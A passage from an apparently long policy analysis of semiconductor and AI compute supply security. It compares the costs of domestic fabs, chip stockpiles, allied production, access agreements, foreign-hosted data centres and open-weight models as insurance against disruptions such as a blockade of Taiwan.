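Japan is also funding Rapidus, a new company that aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027. The government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion by the spring of 2025, although the company had never made a chip for sale. If Rapidus succeeds, it will give Japan and its allies a leading-edge supplier outside Taiwan. But few customers will move an important design to an unproven fab, a problem Intel and Samsung also had in America. An advisory council to Japan's finance ministry calculated in 2024 that the country's chip support over three years had reached 0.71% of national output, compared with 0.21% for the American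 programme.

The Commission's proposal, Britain's action plan and Raimondo's target for the American programme all leave out the yearly chance of disruption and the share of the loss that the spending would prevent. Officials may have made these estimates in private, as the secrecy of the McKinsey study suggests, but voters and auditors cannot check them. The European auditors could test whether the EU would reach 20% of the market, but they had no official figure for how much protection the spending would provide.

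### Whether "security" is a cover for industry support

People have suspected governments of using security to justify ordinary favours since at least the time of the oil quotas. According to the State Department's *Notes on a Meeting of the Cabinet Task Force* (1969), Nixon heard that many people saw a "national security cloak for various industrial interests". The private record supports that suspicion. Bergsten reported that Flanigan, the White House aide handling the decision, already knew that security would be the official reason for keeping import controls. Flanigan saw no need for the National Security Council to meet on the subject, "even for cosmetic reasons".

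Bohi and Russell, in *Continuity and change in oil import policy*, conclude that energy security was never the programme's real goal. They describe the programme as a Christmas tree on which one group after another hung its own advantage. Some of the results were absurd. Because oil arriving overland was exempt from the quotas, Mexican oil came by tanker to Brownsville, Texas, went into Mexico and straight back by truck, and then continued by sea to the East Coast as an overland import.

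The American chip programme has some of the same add-ons, including workforce goals and government shares in Intel, but its origins were different. In 1970 the officials responsible for security backed the cheaper option, while the departments closest to industry defended the quotas. In 2021 and 2023 the national security adviser and the heads of the intelligence agencies pressed for change in classified briefings, where they had no public audience, and chip buyers resisted. Manufacturers such as Intel did stand to gain from subsidies, so the officials' sincerity doesn't prove that the money went to the right places.

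A better test is what a programme buys. A programme designed as insurance would pay first for whatever would be scarcest in a crisis, which for American AI chips is packaging. It would reserve some of the output for hospitals and power grids, and it would shrink if the danger passed. By this standard, the Kumamoto and Dresden fabs look more like insurance than the Arizona fabs did in 2026, even though their chips are far less advanced. Rapidus and the Intel stake look more like ordinary industrial policy, with some security value if they succeed.

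The form of support also affects whether anyone asks if the protection is worth its cost. Bohi and Russell argue that the oil quotas lasted 14 years partly because their cost was hidden, since consumers did not notice that prices had failed to fall. The CHIPS Act grants appeared in the federal budget, where critics could add them up and calculate the cost per job. Washington's move from grants to tariff threats shifts more of the cost into the price of phones and servers, where it will be harder to see and therefore to compare with the protection it buys.

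## Comparisons with stockpiles, allied production and access agreements

Domestic capacity can pass the break-even test and still waste money if a cheaper option would have prevented the same loss. The alternatives are stocks of chips and materials, production in allied countries, agreements that guarantee access, and open-weight models that run on machines a country already has. They differ most in how long they last and in which disruptions they don't protect against.

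### The Hoover proposal

In 2023 a working group run by Stanford's Hoover Institution and the Asia Society recommended two ways to build up chip stocks. The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations* says companies should get a 25% tax credit on chip inventories above 45 days' worth, and the Defense Department should buy key chips for its most important weapons years in advance.

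The credit would go to companies that build chips into other products, such as cars, aircraft, machinery and electronics. *An Insurance Policy for Dependence of US Supply Chains on Foreign Providers* (Ford) explains that these companies already know how to manage chip inventories, which the government does not, but keep them small to save money. Whether 25% is the right rate depends on how much it costs to hold a stock of chips.

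### What it costs to hold $10 billion of chips

A stockpile costs its owner the return that the money could have earned elsewhere, and the chips lose value in storage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the cost of capital for big technology companies at about 6% a year after inflation, or $600 million a year on $10 billion. A government could borrow for less, while a carmaker would probably pay more.

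Some chips lose value faster than others. Carmakers use the same parts for years, so the table uses an assumed loss of 5% a year for car chips. AI chips lose value much faster. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of building AI servers from discarded chips, tracked the second-hand prices of two Nvidia models. By March 2026 an A100 cost $1,900, 84% less than at its release in May 2020, an average fall of 27% a year. A V100 cost $60, 99.4% less than at its release in May 2018, an average fall of 48% a year.

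| $10 billion stock | Interest | Loss of value | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car chips, losing 5% a year | $0.6 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
| AI chips, ageing like the A100 | $0.6 billion | $2.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
| AI chips, ageing like the V100 | $0.6 billion | $4.8 billion | $5.4 billion |

The totals leave out the costs of storage and of topping up the stock as it loses value. The AI figures may be too high for unopened chips because they are based on used chips. *DumpsterCluster* also found that prices fall faster as chips age, so an owner who sold the stock every year and bought newer chips would lose less.

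A shortage can also interrupt the fall in AI chips' resale value. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argued that resale prices did not justify companies' practice of spreading the cost of the chips over five or six years. In the spring of 2026, however, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported high demand even for older chips. A blockade would presumably also raise demand for older chips, but their owner would still bear the loss in value in every year without a blockade.

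Epoch AI assumes that an Nvidia B300 costs $40,000. At that price, $10 billion buys 250,000 chips, about two weeks of Nvidia's 2026 output. Few governments would pay $3.3 billion a year to keep that many in a warehouse when a data centre in everyday use provides the same reserve far more cheaply.

For car chips, the tax credit may be too generous. The proposal leaves open whether companies would receive it once or every year. A yearly credit would pay them $2.5 billion a year to hold a stock that costs $1.1 billion a year to hold, so they would profit from hoarding. A single payment would cover a little over two years of holding costs. For AI chips, even a yearly credit would not cover the 33% holding cost.

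The timing of the credit also matters, because introducing it during a shortage would encourage companies to stockpile chips when they are already scarce. According to Ford, stockpiling by Huawei and other Chinese companies worsened the 2021 shortage.

### A stock compared with a fab

In the earlier example, new American fabs with a $5 billion yearly premium replaced a sixth of the chips missing in a blockade of Taiwan. A stockpile could replace all of them until it ran out. Suppose again that American manufacturers spend $100 billion a year on logic chips and that a blockade removes 60% of the supply. They would lose $5 billion of chips a month, so a $10 billion stockpile on top of their normal inventories would last two months.

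The table uses Bloomberg Economics' estimate that a blockade would cost the United States about $83 billion a month, with 50–90% of that due to missing chips.

| Length of shortage | Loss avoided by the stock | Loss avoided by the fabs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $83–150 billion | $28–50 billion |
| 12 months | $83–150 billion | $83–150 billion |
| 24 months | $83–150 billion | $167–300 billion |

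The fabs and the stock supply the same number of chips in a 12-month shortage, because a sixth of the missing chips for a year equals all of them for two months. The stock is also cheaper. Phone and computer processors probably age faster than car chips but no faster than AI chips, so holding them would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.3 billion a year. The stock would then break even at a yearly blockade risk of 0.7% to 4%, compared with 10–18% for the fabs if the shortage lasted four months and 3–6% if it lasted a year.

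The stock's advantage depends on whether it contains the right chips. If manufacturers could use only half of what it held, the break-even probability would double. It could rise even further, since one missing part can stop a production line.

Companies can also build stockpiles much faster than fabs. Outside a shortage, they could accumulate two months' supply of chips within a year or so, while a fab ordered today might not open until the 2030s.

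### Why chips are harder to store than oil

Members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil equal to 90 days of net imports. Oil keeps for years, and most refineries can use the stored oil. Chips are far more varied. Ford notes that Texas Instruments alone makes as many as 18,000 types and that the industry has 200,000 to 300,000 product lines. Even a reserve of the fifty most common types might be of little use. Memory chips are more standardised, but that also makes buyers less likely to lose every supplier at once.

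This is a good argument against a single government warehouse, but a much weaker one against stocks that companies hold themselves, because each company knows which parts it needs. Honda, for example, ran short of diodes and transistors during the Nexperia dispute. If a carmaker builds 4 million cars a year and each contains $10 of these parts (both invented figures), a three-month stock costs $10 million to buy and about $1.1 million a year to hold. Honda expected the shortage to cost it about $1 billion, so the stock would be worth holding even if such a ban came only once in 900 years.

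The variety of chips a reserve would need also depends partly on how companies design their products. Newkirk (2025), in *An “Open Foundational” Chip Design Standard and Buyers’ Group*, proposes a common design standard and a group of buyers to create a strategic reserve. If many products used the same chip, a reserve could hold fewer types, but companies would first have to redesign their products, which would take years.

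Ford describes another option, a "smart" buffer of common chips worth a few hundred million dollars. A private operator would keep the stock fresh by buying and selling chips in normal times, and the government would take it over in a crisis to supply defence and critical infrastructure. A buffer that small would help hospitals and power grids but not the car industry.

Chips stockpiled for weapons largely avoid the problem of ageing, because a missile designed around a particular chip needs that chip for as long as it is in service, even if nobody else wants it. If the Pentagon buys $1 billion of chips for a weapon and uses them evenly over 20 years, the average stock is worth $500 million and the interest on it is about $30 million a year. Ford warns that the Pentagon generally bases such purchases on peacetime needs. If a war tripled the rate of use, a 20-year supply would last less than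 seven years.

Materials are easier to store than chips because any fab can use them, and chip buyers benefit when their suppliers hold reserves. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese chip makers call on government to stockpile helium, liquid natural gas* reports that Taiwan's chip industry association asked its government to stockpile both during the war with Iran. *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Maremonti, 2026) calls for the European Union and Taiwan to agree on early warnings and stockpiling. Such reserves would help if the Strait of Hormuz closed again, but they would do little for foreign buyers if Taiwan were blockaded, because it could make chips but not ship them.

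### Allied production and the compute coalition

Once stockpiles run out, supply has to come from production, which can be in another country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a "compute coalition", a loose network of democracies that would speed up approval of each other's investments and could give each other preference under export rules.

Their case starts from limits on what the United States can build alone. They cite a forecast that AI data centres will use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The American grid gained the equivalent of only about 50 gigawatts of steady supply between 2000 and 2023, and local opposition to data centres is growing. Canada can offer hydroelectric power, northern Europe wind and a cool climate, and Australia sunshine. An enemy would also find it harder to disable data centres spread across several countries.

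For the United States, this is cheap insurance, because location changes the cost of a data centre by only a few per cent. It protects US allies less, because they also need protection from the US government, and American companies would probably own many of the coalition's machines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that a country does not automatically control the models hosted there, and that a local copy becomes outdated without updates from its provider.

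Other allies are too close to the likely fighting. By April 2026, 14 countries had signed Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains, according to the Stimson Center. Seven of the 13 besides the United States are in regions where a war over Taiwan or with Iran could disrupt production or shipping. Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Singapore are in East or South-East Asia, and Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are in the Middle East.

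Suppose the premium is $3 billion a year for a fab in an allied country and $5 billion for the same fab at home. The allied fab is better value only if it could deliver in more than 60% of the crises in which the domestic one could. A Japanese fab might not be able to deliver during a war over Taiwan, but a German one probably could if Germany allowed it to export the chips.

An ally short of chips might well supply itself first. The Defense Production Act already lets the US government put some customers ahead of others for scarce parts. Buyers who depend on allied production therefore need some claim on it.

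### What makes a promise of access enforceable

Large companies already buy such claims. Ford writes that Apple, Google and Amazon often get priority from chipmakers because they place huge orders and help pay for new capacity. Qualcomm signed a $4.2 billion purchase agreement to fund the expansion of GlobalFoundries' New York fab. Governments can do the same, as Japan did when it required the Kumamoto fabs to raise output during shortages. A priority contract can cost much less than a new fab, but only if the supplier has output to divert.

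A supplier can honor these contracts only if its government allows it to, and in June 2026 Anthropic was not free to do so. Protection against an ally's order therefore requires a promise from the ally's government. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such agreements include published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies if the supplier country breaks the agreement. Even without a remedy, a few weeks' notice would let a hospital switch to another model in an orderly way.

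A foreign government could hardly force Washington to honour the agreement in an emergency, so it would have to rely on Washington having something to lose by breaking it. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest bargaining with what the other side needs, such as ASML's lithography machines or Taiwan's chips. The Netherlands could threaten to stop servicing machines in American fabs, although this would also hurt ASML. Most small states cannot make such a threat, so they would do better to negotiate as a group. American AI companies' foreign sales give Washington another reason to keep its word, but they did not prevent the June order.

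Promises to supply chips to an ally are least reliable in a worldwide shortage, when the ally most needs them kept. An American supplier can normally ship chips abroad without leaving American customers short, but during a blockade of Taiwan, American companies would want every chip it exported, and the temptation to break the promise would be greatest. Taking delivery early is safer, because a ministry doesn't need permission to use chips already installed in its own building.

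Access can also require political concessions. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. A government comparing options should consider such concessions as well as the financial cost.

### Data centres hosted abroad

A country can also keep its own data centre in another country. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) calls these sites digital embassies, because the client state's law governs their data. Estonia stores records in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty, and Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

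A Bahraini law lets foreign customers use approved cloud centres under their own country's law. Saudi Arabia has drafted a law that offers three arrangements, ranging from a site wholly under the client's law to a shared site where that law covers only the client's own work. Such laws are quicker to use than a treaty, but the host can presumably repeal them without its clients' consent.

The World Economic Forum recommends that clients using a foreign site be able to encrypt their data without giving anyone else the keys, and to move it elsewhere if relations with the host country worsen. It also recommends that they rehearse the switch to that site and have protection against the host taking back capacity when its own demand surges.

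The host can still cut the power to machines holding encrypted data, even though it can't read the data. Legal immunity doesn't protect the data from drone attacks either. Bahrain had one of the first laws granting this immunity, yet Amazon's customers lost any data they had stored only there. As with any copy kept abroad, the client is safest if it owns the machines and the host is a friendly country far from any likely war.

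### Open-weight models on existing machines

If a country already has suitable machines, an open-weight model is the cheapest hedge, because downloading it is usually free and the main expense is staff. The 64 chips needed to run one copy of Kimi K3 would cost about $2.6 million at the assumed B300 price, and they can do other work until an emergency.

An open-weight model protects its users if an ally withdraws a closed model or a supplier closes their account. It also helps if an AI company goes bankrupt, a danger that Woodward and Rogoyski take seriously because leading developers depend heavily on investors' confidence. It does not replace missing chips or bombed buildings. If it runs on a foreign company's cloud, a general shutdown of that cloud would stop it too.

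Stored models also date quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that developers announce a version's retirement after a median of 11 months, by which time its share of use has fallen to a fortieth of its peak. Users leave for rivals' better models, but the old version still works as well as it did at release. A tax office could use it for years. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that much of cyber defence, such as sorting logs and reviewing code, does not need the newest model either, although defenders would be at a disadvantage against attackers who had one. A government should therefore replace its stored copy at least once a year.

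A second supplier is even simpler to arrange, but two American suppliers could receive the same government order on the same day. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend using suppliers from different countries where possible, with an open-weight model as a further fallback.

### The cheapest cover for each disruption

In the table, cover counts as adequate if it would prevent most of the avoidable loss for as long as the disruption is likely to last. The costs and times are rough judgements based on the examples above.

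| Disruption | Cheapest adequate cover | Extra yearly cost | Time to set up | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo on older chips | Stocks at the companies that use them | About 11% of the stock's value | Months | About three months, then other suppliers |
| Embargo on a mineral | A stock, then a refinery in an allied country | Mostly interest, plus the refinery's premium | Months for the stock, years for the refinery | Indefinitely once the refinery opens |
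| Blockade of Taiwan lasting a few months | Chip stocks, with essential users first | 11–33% of the stock's value | About a year | Two months for $10 billion in the example |
| Blockade or war lasting over a year | Fabs and packaging outside the war zone, in an allied country if it would deliver | Billions of dollars | Several years | As long as tools and materials last |
| Ally withdraws an AI model | Second supplier and a stored open-weight model | Staff and testing | Weeks, if the machines exist | About a year before it needs replacing |
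| Ally orders a cloud shutdown | Domestically run data centre in everyday use | Perhaps 5% more than a foreign one | Two to four years for a large one | Until the chips wear out |
| War damage to data centres | Copies abroad on the client's own machines | Low for records, high for AI | Months for records | As long as the host stays friendly |

Domestic fabs are the last resort in a long cut-off, and only for countries that could run them. The United States might need its own if a war over Taiwan also disrupted Japan and South Korea, since few other allies make leading-edge chips. A small state that couldn't run fabs would depend on whatever its allies could spare once its stocks ran out, so it should spend its money on a claim to their output.

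As protection against a general cloud shutdown, nothing fully replaces machines whose operator is subject to the country's own courts, though these machines need not run everything. Singapore keeps more than 70% of its eligible government systems on commercial clouds, according to the World Economic Forum, but in 2024 it committed S$270 million to a new domestic supercomputer.

Classified military work is the clearest case for domestic capacity. A foreign operator could cut off an army's access to compute during a war, and a foreign host might learn the army's plans. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country which trains and runs military models domestically keeps control of the models, the data and the security around them. This requires a secure data centre but not a fab, because the country can buy the chips in advance. The data centre is expensive for its size because the armed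 forces cannot rent out idle machines to cover part of the cost.
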